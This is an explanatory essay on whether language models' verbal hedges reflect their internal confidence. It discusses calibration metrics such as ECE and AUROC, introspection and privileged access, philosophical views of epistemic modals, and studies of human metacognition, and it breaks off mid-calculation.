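# Whether a Language Model's Hedges Reflect Its Uncertainty

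## Hedges, confidence and introspection in language models

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "might", "probably" or "I think". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also hedge. Steyvers and Peters observe in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) that people rely heavily on such wording when they decide how far to trust an answer. This reliance is usually justified when the speaker is a person. Someone who tells a driver "it's probably the next left" has some doubt about the route and has noticed it. But a language model learned its hedges from text that people wrote, and it may have no reliable way of inspecting its own states. It remains an open question whether a model's "probably" is evidence of how confident it is.

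A missing hedge can mislead a reader as much as an unwarranted one. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). A reader who took its unhedged answers as confident, and therefore correct, would have been wrong more often than not.

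### Kinds of hedge

Linguists have long sorted hedges by what they weaken. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) draw on that literature to distinguish approximators such as "about" and "somewhat", which make the content of a claim less precise, from plausibility shields such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to it. "Undoubtedly" and "I am certain" strengthen a claim. Phrases that give a source, like "according to Wikipedia", can weaken or strengthen a claim.

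For judging what a model's hedge is evidence of, it is more useful to divide hedges by whether they mention the speaker. Modal words such as "might", "possibly" and "probably" do not, so "The town might be older" is, on its face, a sentence about a town. Accounts differ on how such a sentence conveys the speaker's uncertainty. Harr (2019), in a doctoral dissertation, describes a received view on which "John might be contagious" implies, by its meaning, that the speaker is uncertain. Harr rejects that view and argues that the sentence is about John's circumstances. First-person phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure" mention the speaker and, read literally, describe the speaker's state of mind.

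Neither sort of hedge is a reliable sign of doubt, even among people. Speakers hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and someone can say "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" with no doubt that the other person did. They also hedge to limit the embarrassment of being wrong. Hedging words are also imprecise. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%.

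Requested confidence is the number or category a model gives when someone asks how sure it is of an answer, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. Users seldom ask for this, but researchers often do because numbers are easy to score. In a survey of 53 publications, Ulmer and colleagues found that 61% of the methods used numerical expressions, while only 19% considered hedges worked naturally into the answer. Much of the apparent evidence about hedges therefore concerns numerical confidence instead.

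Hedges can be spontaneous, meaning that the model produces them without being told to express uncertainty, or they can be instructed. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) got no hedges when they put factual questions to GPT and Gemini models of the time with a plain prompt, so they told the models to hedge when uncertain. Many later experiments do the same. For example, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) instruct models to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. A model that hedges well with such an instruction may still hedge badly, or never, without one.

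### How a model writes "probably"

The discussion from here on uses an invented example in which someone asks a language model when a small town was founded, and the model answers, "It was probably founded in 1586."

The model produced that sentence one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. After "It was", the model might give 0.5 to "founded" and 0.3 to "probably", with the rest spread over other words. This time the program drew "probably", but on another run it might have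 drawn "founded", and the hedge would have been missing even though the model was the same. "Probably" also came before "1586", so the model produced the hedge before the answer contained a year, though the network may already have been computing one.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts tokens in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of parameters so that the true next token gets a higher probability. People write "probably" more often in some settings than in others, so the model learns to give the word a higher probability in those settings.

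After pretraining, a language model does little more than continue text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model added George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, including instruction tuning, which uses example requests and responses to teach it to answer in the expected format.

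Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes answers, receives scores for them, and shifts towards answers that score higher. One source of scores is human ratings. People compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which ones people prefer, and the reward model then scores the first model's output. Lambert regards this stage as largely a matter of style. The other main source is an automatic check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) explains that in mathematics or programming, a rule can compare the final answer with the known one and give a reward only if they match.

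In its basic form, neither kind of score compares a hedge with the model's own confidence. A human rater sees only the text and may like or dislike the word "probably". An automatic check for "1586" gives the same score with or without the hedge. If hedges still appear where the model is uncertain, it is because similar statements were hedged in the training text, because raters favoured hedges there, or because something inside the model that tracks uncertainty came to influence the wording. Much of the difficulty in judging whether hedges reflect uncertainty is telling these explanations apart.

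### Credence, calibration and ranking

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that a town dates from 1586 thinks it more likely than not, and would be only mildly surprised to be wrong. Keeling and Street think it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.

A language model's next-token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, not the model's credence in a claim about the world. Suppose that after "founded in" the model gives 0.4 to "1586" and 0.3 to "the", as the start of "the late sixteenth century". This doesn't mean the model has a credence of 0.4 that the town dates from 1586, because the other continuation is compatible with the same date.

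Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. A forecaster who says "70%" on a hundred occasions is well calibrated if about seventy of the forecasts come true. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

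Take a model that answers twenty questions. It gives ten of the answers at 90% confidence, and seven are right. It gives the other ten at 60%, and six are right. The gap in the first group is 0.20 and in the second it is zero. Each group holds half of the answers, so:

ECE = (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (10/20) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

A model that overstated its accuracy by ten points on every answer would also score 0.10, so the score does not show where the model's confidence is wrong.

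Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be useless. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a hypothetical model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the wrong answers. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones needs a separate measure, commonly AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

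The twenty answers above have an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than chance. Relabeling all the 90% answers as 70% would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers would stay the same. A model can also have a perfect AUROC and a high ECE. If it assigns 99% to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones, its AUROC is perfect, but if half of its answers are wrong, its ECE is close to 0.5.

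How high an AUROC needs to be depends on the use. In the literature that Yona and colleagues reviewed in 2026, values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns that one model's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones better than another's merely because the model is better at the task, even if it is no better at judging its own answers.

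The two measures can give conflicting results for the same model on the same questions. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used people's ratings of hedged sentences to train a small program that converts wording into a confidence score. They then gave GPT-5-mini factual questions from NQ-Open. When they asked only the question and scored the wording of the answer, ECE was 0.25 and AUROC 0.54. When they asked the model to state its confidence as a number, ECE rose to 0.32 and AUROC to 0.74. The stated numbers matched the model's actual accuracy less closely on average, but they were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

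### Introspection and privileged access

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a means of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, and only one's own. A person who discovers her anger by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. She ordinarily has privileged access, meaning that she is better placed than others to know her own state. Philosophers disagree about how direct or reliable that access is. For language models, the disagreement is partly about how strict the definition of introspection should be. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, on which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the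 description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, find this too weak. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeper's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. His report that he has a fever is accurate, and the fever caused it by way of the thermometer, but anyone could have read the thermometer. They require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In what follows, introspection means forming a report about one's own state by accessing that state, and privileged access means access that an outsider with the same text does not have.

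### Three questions about one hedge

Return to the town, and suppose that readers take "probably" to mean a chance of about 70%.

A model's hedges are calibrated if they match how often its claims are true. Testing this requires collecting many claims that the model prefaced with "probably" and checking whether about 70% of them are true. A single answer is not enough, because if the model says the town probably dates from 1586, "probably" is not a mistake even if the town dates from 1590.

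Whether the hedge fits the model's internal confidence is a separate question. Researchers measure internal confidence from the model's probabilities, its repeated answers or its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), and use it as a stand-in for credence. Suppose they ask for the town's founding year ten times and get 1586 seven times. The internal confidence is then 0.7, and the hedge fits. Yona and colleagues (2024) call this fit faithfulness. They score a single claim as 1 minus the gap between internal confidence and decisiveness, which is how sure the sentence sounds to a reader on a scale from 0 to 1. The hedged sentence has a decisiveness of 0.7, so it scores 1 − |0.7 − 0.7| = 1. If all ten answers had been 1586, the score would have been 0.7, because the model would have hedged a claim it gave every time. The score does not depend on the town's actual age. Liu and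 Cohan rely less on human readers, because a model might use "perhaps" in its own way and the word would still carry information if the model used it consistently.

When a model's "probably" matches its internal confidence, the word may have come from access to that confidence, which would be introspection, or from something else that happened to give the same result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states in general.

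A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose a model writes "probably" before every founding year and is right about 70% of them. Its hedges are calibrated. But they are not faithful if the model gives 1586 every time for this town and a different year each time for another, because it hedges both answers in the same way.

A model's hedges can also match its internal confidence but misstate the odds that its claims are true. Suppose a model is giving founding years and says "probably" whenever its repeated answers agree about seven times in ten. If it learned many of those years from an inaccurate website that was common in its training text, only three in ten of the claims with "probably" might be true.

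A harder case is a model that passes both tests without introspection. Such a model might have learned to write "probably" about obscure towns and to state the dates of capital cities flatly. Its repeated answers also vary more and contain more mistakes when the question is about an obscure town, so its hedges are roughly calibrated and roughly faithful. But someone who saw only the question could have put the hedges in the same places. Yona and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, without sensing its own state.

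Introspection doesn't guarantee that a model's hedges match its confidence, or that its confidence is well calibrated. A model could have real access to an internal confidence of 0.95 and still write "probably" because its training rewarded a modest tone. It could also accurately report a confidence that is badly mistaken.

### Four views of what a hedge is

Which of these questions matters most depends on what one takes a hedge to be.

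On the report view, "It was probably founded in 1586" is partly a statement about the model's own confidence, and it is credible only if the model has introspective access to that confidence.

According to the expression view, a hedge shows uncertainty without describing it, much as a wince shows pain. *Informational dynamics of epistemic possibility modals* (Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2018) develops a formal version of this view for human speech, in which "might" fundamentally expresses a lack of belief.

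On the learned-manner view, the model hedges where the writers of its training text hedged or where raters preferred hedging. Zhou and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, suggesting that models may be mimicking observed language use.

On the track-record view, how informative a hedge is depends on how reliable it has been in the past. Someone who only wants to know how much to trust "1586" doesn't need to decide whether the hedge expresses any credence.

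## The view that a hedge is a report and needs introspection

Someone who says that a town might date from 1586 seems to be telling her listener about the limits of her own knowledge. Barnett (2009), in *Yalcin on 'Might'*, calls this the natural view of "might". On this view, anyone who sincerely says that something might be so is talking about her own epistemic state, meaning what she knows, believes or is certain of. One version says that "It might date from 1586" means that nothing the speaker is certain of rules out that date. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, defend a similar view that they call orthodox, on which the sentence is about what some person or group, determined by the context, knows. Both works respond to the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who rejects the natural view because of how "might" behaves inside longer sentences.

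The purpose of hedges also supports this view. Van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, assumes that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true. Without hedges, someone who thought the answer was probably 1586 but didn't know would have to keep quiet or pretend to know. With a hedge, she can share what she thinks and let her listener know how far to rely on it. Van Elswyk argues that hedging persists because it gives listeners this warning. Hedges can also shield speakers from blame, but if they did only that, listeners would gain nothing from them and would soon ignore them. On this account, "probably" need not be part of what the sentence states, but listeners can still learn about the speaker's position from its presence or absence.

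### The testimony argument

Applied to language models, the view leads to a short argument.

1. A hedge reports how confident the speaker is.
2. A report about the speaker's own state is good evidence of that state only if the speaker can detect it.
3. Nobody has shown that language models can detect their own confidence.
4. So nobody has shown that a model's hedges are good testimony about its credence.

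The conclusion is only that readers have no grounds for treating "probably" as a model's report of its own confidence. Models may still have credences, and their hedges may even often be apt. If van Elswyk is right about plain statements, the same conclusion applies to the unhedged "It was founded in 1586", since that sentence signals knowledge and the model may be unable to tell whether it has any.

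The argument assumes that the model has some level of confidence to report. Keeling and Street hold that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, but that such attributions are open to sceptical doubt. If models had no credences, a hedge read as a report would have nothing to describe, and the sceptical conclusion would follow more directly.

On this view, a good report requires detecting the state it describes. A cough can be evidence of a cold that the person coughing hasn't noticed, but it isn't testimony. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model's testimony about itself should be accurate and should arise because it is true, not from a correlation that the model learned separately. The difference matters when the correlation fails. A model that had merely learned to hedge about small towns would still say "I'm not sure" about a town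 whose history is repeated on thousands of web pages, even if it gave the same date every time. That hedge would be misleading, and a model that detected its own confidence would have left it out.

On whether models can detect their confidence, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) judge in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that current evidence is insufficient to show that models monitor their own states. They may not, since models learn by predicting text that other systems wrote, and the LessWrong post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* questions how introspection would help with that task. One commenter suggests that humans, by contrast, evolved to introspect well because teaching a skill often involves describing one's own thinking. The same commenter thinks the argument about models is too simple, since the internet contains many examples of people introspecting. That seems a fair point, but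 a model could learn from those examples how introspective people talk without learning to consult its own states.

### Why some hedges fit the view better than others

The view is most plausible for "I'm not sure", because the truth of that phrase depends on the speaker's state. It is nearly as plausible when a user asks "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" and the model answers "70", which is hard to read as anything but a description of the model's confidence. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct is slightly different, because one could estimate that from the question's difficulty without introspection.

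What "I think" means depends largely on the question. Van Elswyk gives a pair of exchanges, adapted here to the town. If someone is asked "When was it founded?" and replies "I think it was founded in 1586", she is answering a question about the town, and "I think" only weakens her answer. If she is asked "When do you think it was founded?", she can use the same words to make a plain statement about her own opinion. Van Elswyk repeats Wittgenstein's warning against confusing a hesitant assertion with an assertion of hesitancy. Users who ask a chatbot factual questions are mostly asking about the world, so its "I think" will usually mark a hesitant assertion.

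"Probably" is harder to treat as a report. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, separate hedges like "I think" and "I suspect", which attribute to the speaker a weak attitude towards the claim, from hedges like "perhaps" and "might", which indicate that the speaker's evidence is of a kind usually thought unreliable. They also point out that "probably" can belong to the claim itself. The way to contradict "Jane probably left the party" is to say that her leaving is highly improbable if the question is who probably left, but to say that only Jack left if the question is who left. In the first case, "probably" is about the odds and doesn't weaken the speaker's commitment. "It was probably founded in 1586" can likewise summarize what the surviving records support. A model could get that right by repeating a historian's judgement, without drawing on its own confidence.

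This limits what we can conclude about one kind of wording from evidence about another. If models turned out to be poor at stating percentages on request, that would be evidence that they report their own confidence poorly, but much weaker evidence about whether an unprompted "probably" reflects their uncertainty.

### How well people detect their own states

If hedges need introspection, then human hedges need it too, and psychologists have found that human introspection is patchy. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were all identical. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but no one mentioned position when giving reasons. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied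 that position had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson retell an older experiment by the psychologist Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to hang a weight on one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

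The study that bears most directly on language models compared people's reports about their own judgments with outsiders' predictions. Women read a job application and then judged the applicant's likability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, to measure how much each one affected each judgment. The women then said how much each detail had influenced them. Another group, who never saw the application, said how details of that sort would influence them. For intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' predictions correlated 0.98. For the other three judgments, the women's reports were inaccurate, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. Critics have since objected to the statistics, and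 a reanalysis found signs that the women had some access to their own reasoning.

Nisbett and Wilson drew a standard from this study that is useful regardless of its results. An accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than one an observer could give from a general description of the situation.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is about causes, though, and a hedge doesn't usually mention a cause. They accept that people have private knowledge of their current sensations, emotions and plans, and of what they are attending to. "I'm not sure" describes a private state of this kind. Their findings cast doubt on hedges that give a reason, such as "I'm not sure, because the records are poor."

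Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, tested something closer to confidence. Students studied Hebrew word pairs for five seconds each. After each pair, they estimated the percentage chance that they would later recall the second word on seeing the first. If people read the strength of a memory directly, as one hypothesis held, their predictions should rise and fall with it. In the first experiment, 16 students went through the same list twice. Their recall improved by 30 percentage points the second time, but their predictions rose by only 16. Across the whole experiment, students predicted a 35-point advantage for easy pairs over hard ones, slightly more than the actual 29. Koriat concluded that people infer how well they will remember from cues, such as how closely related the words are, how familiar something feels or how easily it comes to mind.

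Such cues can mislead people. Koriat describes earlier work in which people saw the answers to general-knowledge questions in advance. They then recalled those answers faster and were more confident in them, and the speed may have raised their confidence.

A second experiment ran for four rounds with the same 70 pairs. Koriat matched each student with another and measured how well the partner's predictions fitted the first student's recall. The measure was gamma, a correlation from −1 to 1 that, like AUROC, depends only on how the predictions order the items. In the first round the students' own predictions scored 0.66 and their partners' 0.63, so students predicted their own recall only slightly better than their partners did. By the fourth round the students' own predictions had risen to 0.89, while their partners' had fallen to 0.58. Koriat attributed the difference to personal cues that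 the students had begun to use, including their memory of whether they had recalled a pair on the previous test. A model answering a question in a fresh conversation is perhaps more like a student in the first round, since it has no memory of earlier attempts. It might still have other private cues, such as how strongly its internal activations support alternative dates.

### The objection from human hedging

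These findings count against the testimony argument. In Koriat's first round, the students predicted their own recall almost no better than a stranger could, but still far better than chance. A hedge like "I'll probably forget this one" was informative even though the student had mostly inferred it from the difficulty of the words. If people can hedge usefully with so little introspection, it seems unfair to demand more of a language model.

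A defender can reply that listeners have other grounds for trusting what people say. Van Elswyk proposes that a social norm governs hedged and unhedged statements alike: a speaker should make a statement only if she is in the epistemic position it signals. She should state a claim plainly only if she knows it, and say "probably" only if the claim is probable for her. People come to value keeping such norms for its own sake. They also criticise those who break them, and a speaker with a bad reputation loses the cooperation of others. Van Elswyk cites repeated studies in which listeners found speakers more believable if they were hesitant when wrong and confident when right. Listeners can also adjust to individuals. Someone who knows that a friend says "probably" even when he is certain can take his "probably" as a yes.

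Much of this is missing when the speaker is a chatbot. A model can't lose friends by sounding too sure, and a user it misleads may never find out. Training can penalize bad hedging, but human raters don't ordinarily compare a model's hedges with its confidence. Readers also have less in common with a model than with each other. Koriat's students could at first predict one another's recall because they found much the same pairs difficult, but a reader can't assume that a model finds the same questions hard as she does.

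The reply only partly rescues the argument. Norms can stop people from misrepresenting how confident they are, but they cannot make a person's "probably" informative if she has no idea when she is likely to be wrong. The human case therefore suggests the weaker requirement that a speaker's hedges follow reliable cues, from which she may infer her confidence, and that something keeps the hedges in line with those cues. A model might meet that requirement without introspecting. But if the cues are public, like the obscurity of a town, the reader could use them too and would learn nothing extra from the hedge.

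### What the view predicts

If hedges are reports and models cannot detect their own confidence, a model's hedges should indicate its confidence no better than an informed outsider's guesses. Koriat's exchange of predictions between students suggests a way to test this. The outsider could be a person or another model. They would see the questions and the model's answers with the hedges removed, and would know how well the model generally performs on each kind of question. They would then guess how confident the model was in each answer.

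The comparison has to be with the model's internal confidence, not with the truth. A historian who knows the right founding dates might predict very well which of the model's dates were wrong, but this would show nothing about the model's access to itself. The outsider should also get no more computation than the model used, which is the condition Song and colleagues place on privileged access.

Suppose a model, when asked repeatedly about two towns that look equally obscure, gives the same date for one and varying dates for the other. An outsider who sees only one answer about each town has no reason to treat them differently. If the model regularly hedged in cases like the second but not the first, its hedges would contain information that the outsider lacked. That would be evidence against the claim that models cannot detect their own confidence.

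## The view that a hedge expresses uncertainty without reporting it

Expressivists about epistemic modals, which include "might", "probably" and "certainly", think these words work somewhat like "ouch". Someone who stubs her toe and says "ouch" expresses her pain without describing it. The word is usually good evidence of pain, and she doesn't have to examine the pain before saying it, but it is neither true nor false. "I am in pain" does describe her pain, and would be false if she felt none. On the expressivist view, "It might rain" expresses the speaker's uncertainty about rain without describing that uncertainty. If expressivists are right, the first premise of the testimony argument is false, at least for hedges that don't mention the speaker.

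Plain statements express beliefs without reporting them. *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief* (Dogramaci 2016) gives the example "Birds fly". A person who says this expresses her belief that birds fly, but she is talking about birds, not herself. The philosophers Eric Swanson and Seth Yalcin extended the idea to degrees of belief, and Yalcin named the result credal expressivism. On this view, "Ed is probably late" expresses a fairly high credence that Ed is late. Swanson stresses that everyday speech contains more elaborate phrases of this kind. Someone who says that one outcome is twice as likely as another plausibly expresses a ratio between two of her credences, even if she couldn't put a number on either.

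Unlike "ouch", "might" can be used in an if-clause, as in "If it might rain, take an umbrella." If the meaning of "might" is the state of mind it expresses, it is hard to say what the word contributes to a longer sentence like this one, whose speaker may not be in that state. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, though some of the best evidence for expressivism also comes from longer sentences.

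### Yalcin's argument

"It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds contradictory. So does "It is raining and I don't know that it is raining", a type of sentence philosophers associate with G. E. Moore. Moore's sentence could easily be true, but it is odd to say because a plain statement signals knowledge, which the speaker then denies having. On the report view, the "might" sentence should be odd for the same reason, since "it might not be raining" describes what the speaker knows.

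Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, tested this by putting both sentences after "suppose". "Suppose it is raining and I don't know it" is easy to imagine, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" is barely intelligible. The same contrast appears after "if". On the report view, both sentences describe rain that somebody doesn't know about, so both should be easy to understand.

"It is not raining" and "it might be raining" can't simply contradict each other, though they seem to. If they did, the truth of "it might be raining" would rule out "it is not raining", and one could conclude from the mere possibility of rain that it is raining, which is absurd. But if both claims can be true together, it should be possible to suppose them both.

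Yalcin avoids this problem by evaluating "might" against a body of information, which he represents as the set of possibilities that the information leaves open. If the information about the town leaves open 1586 and 1590, "It might date from 1586" holds, because at least one possibility in the set has the town founded in 1586. The word "suppose" replaces this set with the set of possibilities compatible with what the listener is supposing. To suppose both that the town doesn't date from 1586 and that it might, the listener would need a set in which no possibility has that date and at least one does, which is impossible. But "might" still doesn't imply "does", because a set can contain a 1586 possibility alongside others. For "probably", Yalcin adds probabilities to the information.

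Yalcin's account also makes sense of remarks about animals. Suppose a guard dog, Fido, hears a noise and leaves the room, and his owner explains that Fido thinks there might be an intruder downstairs. If "might" described the thinker's own state, the owner would be saying that Fido has a belief about what his own beliefs leave open. Yalcin finds it implausible that the truth of the remark depends on whether a dog is self-aware. On his account, the remark is true as long as Fido's beliefs don't rule out an intruder. A language model could perhaps be uncertain in the same way, without representing that it is uncertain.

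The argument hasn't settled the matter. Barnett replies in *Yalcin on 'Might'* that at least one version of the natural view escapes it. Dorr and Hawthorne explain the puzzling sentences without giving up their orthodox view. In *How to Embed an Epistemic Modal*, Silk also defends an account on which context determines whose information matters, though he thinks others who hold such accounts have taken the objections too lightly. Defenders of these accounts can reply that the surrounding words can change whose information "might" is about. After "suppose", it could be about what the supposition leaves open, and the odd sentences would then be incoherent for much the reason Yalcin gives. A plain "It might rain" could still be about the speaker's information. The "suppose" examples therefore count most heavily against the simplest report view, on which "might" always describes the speaker's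 state.

### Disagreeing about the keys

Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals*, motivate expressivism with an ordinary conversation. One person can't find her keys. A friend says they might be in the drawer, and she answers, "No, I already checked there." If the friend was describing his own information, she has no grounds to contradict him, because he knows better than she does what his information leaves open. If he was describing their combined information, he had no grounds for the claim, since he didn't know what she had already ruled out. Expressivism offers a simpler explanation: he expressed a state of mind that leaves the drawer open, she expressed one that rules it out, and they disagree because nobody can be in both states at once.

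Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld define the expressed state exactly. They represent what someone believes as a set of possibilities, *s*, and take "might *p*" to express the property of not supporting not-*p*, which some such sets have. They make this property part of the sentence's meaning, whereas they read Yalcin and several others as deriving it from the meaning together with the context. This dispute matters little for judging a model's hedges, because both sides agree about which state "might" expresses.

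The definition is easy to satisfy. Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld mention a refinement by Yalcin, prompted by a case in which Jane has never heard of Topeka. Nothing she believes rules out rain there, but it would be wrong to say she believes that it might be raining in Topeka. They set the refinement aside, but it matters for language models. A model with no information about a town also fails to rule out 1586. For its "might" to express more than a lack of information, something in the model has to make 1586 a live option.

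### Learning one's confidence by considering the world

Expressivism may also help to explain how people know how confident they are. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war thinks about armies and governments, not about her own mind, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief. As Tang explains in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Alex Byrne turned the observation into a rule of inference: from the premise *p*, conclude "I believe that *p*". Anyone who reasons from a premise believes it, so the conclusion is true. There are exceptions, however. A patient in therapy may learn that she believes a friend betrayed her, while still answering "no" when asked whether the friend did.

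Byrne's rule covers all-or-nothing belief, and Dogramaci extends it to degrees of belief. Suppose a person thinks about the prospects of war and concludes, "There probably will be one". By Byrne's rule, she can then conclude that she believes there probably will be a war. On the expressivist view, believing this is the same as having a high credence that there will be a war. So she can correctly say that she has a high credence without ever inspecting it.

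Dogramaci also considers a person who notices a "probably" in her inner speech and infers her credence from it. He counts this as a special kind of access because nobody else can hear her inner speech. A language model's written reasoning is not private in this way. If a model writes "probably 1586" in its reasoning and then tells the user it is fairly confident, anyone who can read the reasoning could have drawn the same conclusion.

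Tang is pessimistic about transparency for degrees of belief, the idea that people learn how confident they are by attending to the world. If "there will probably be a war" merely expresses the speaker's confidence, then she isn't judging anything about the world when she says it, so her answer can't show that people learn their confidence this way. For transparency to hold, "probably" would have to refer to something objective, and Tang argues that none of the usual candidates matches people's confidence. In one example, Ida knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. She is 50% confident that it will land heads, although she thinks the objective chance of heads is either 1 or 0.

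The strength of the evidence fits the coin case better, since Ida's evidence supports heads to degree 0.5, but it doesn't fit other cases. Someone can remain 70% confident in a claim long after forgetting who told him, when he no longer has any evidence to assess. Tang also describes Callum, a trainee doctor who can't tell what the test results show about a tumour. A senior colleague tells him how likely it is to be benign, but a loud noise prevents him from hearing whether the answer was "very likely" or "very unlikely". He now knows that the evidence points strongly one way or the other, but he is still only about 50% confident that the tumour is benign.

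For the purpose of judging hedges, the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Tang allows that a speaker could correctly learn how confident she is from her own expressive "probably", and objects only to citing this as support for transparency. A reader deciding how far to trust "1586" needs the word to match the confidence, however philosophers describe the connection between them. A language model may even resemble the man who has forgotten his source. Training inclines the model towards some dates over others, but the model usually can't look up which texts produced that inclination. Its "probably" could express the inclination even if it has no evidence left to weigh.

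Parent (2025), in *Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, makes a stronger claim about numerical probabilities. Parent argues that when a person utters "The probability of *p* is *n*" in a reflex-like way, she is, by psychological law, expressing her own judgment. A principle from the philosopher David Lewis ties rational credences to judgments of objective chance, so if she is rational, her credence in *p* must be *n*. Hearing herself say the sentence can therefore give her reason to be certain what her credence is. The argument is a response to a puzzle that goes back to Hume. Someone with a credence of 0.95 may be slightly unsure that she has assessed it correctly. By a standard rule, this doubt lowers the credence below 0.95, and doubts about the doubt lower it further.

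Parent's law is about people and may not apply to a model's requested confidence. When asked how confident it is, a model may write "70%" immediately and without visible working, which can look like one of Parent's reflexes. But the model might write that figure by reflex because it is a common one to give, and the number would then express no judgment about the town.

### What the view requires of a language model

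Applied to models, the view implies that a hedge can reflect uncertainty the model hasn't inspected, as long as the uncertain state itself leads the model to use it. Suppose that, as a model processes the question about the town, its activations favour 1586 but also give some support to 1590. If this mixed support makes "probably" more likely to follow "It was", the hedge depends on the uncertainty. The model doesn't need to represent itself as uncertain, just as a person's voice can waver before she notices her own doubt.

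On this view, a model could hedge well and still be poor at rating its confidence from 0 to 100, because a rating, unlike "probably", describes the speaker. A model might still get the rating right in the way Dogramaci describes, by considering how likely the date is and then restating the answer as a fact about itself.

The view doesn't require the model to introspect, but it does require the model's uncertainty to cause its wording. The model might instead write "probably" only because the town is obscure, regardless of its support for particular dates. Philosophers disagree on whether the word would then still express uncertainty. According to Dogramaci, Yalcin suggests that a speaker must be in the state she expresses and that the state must cause her words. Dogramaci is inclined to deny this, and holds that an insincere speaker still expresses a belief she doesn't have. In his sense,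 a model's "probably" could express uncertainty merely because the word conventionally does so in English. Anyone who wants to use the hedge as evidence about the model needs the causal sense, and finding out whether internal confidence causes the wording requires experiments on the model's activations.

Even a real causal link can be too weak to be of much use. Suppose half of a model's answers about towns come from an uncertain state. It writes "probably" in 30% of those answers and in 10% of the others. For a reader who sees "probably", the chance that the model was uncertain rises from 50% to:

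0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

For a reader who sees no hedge, it falls only to:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 44%

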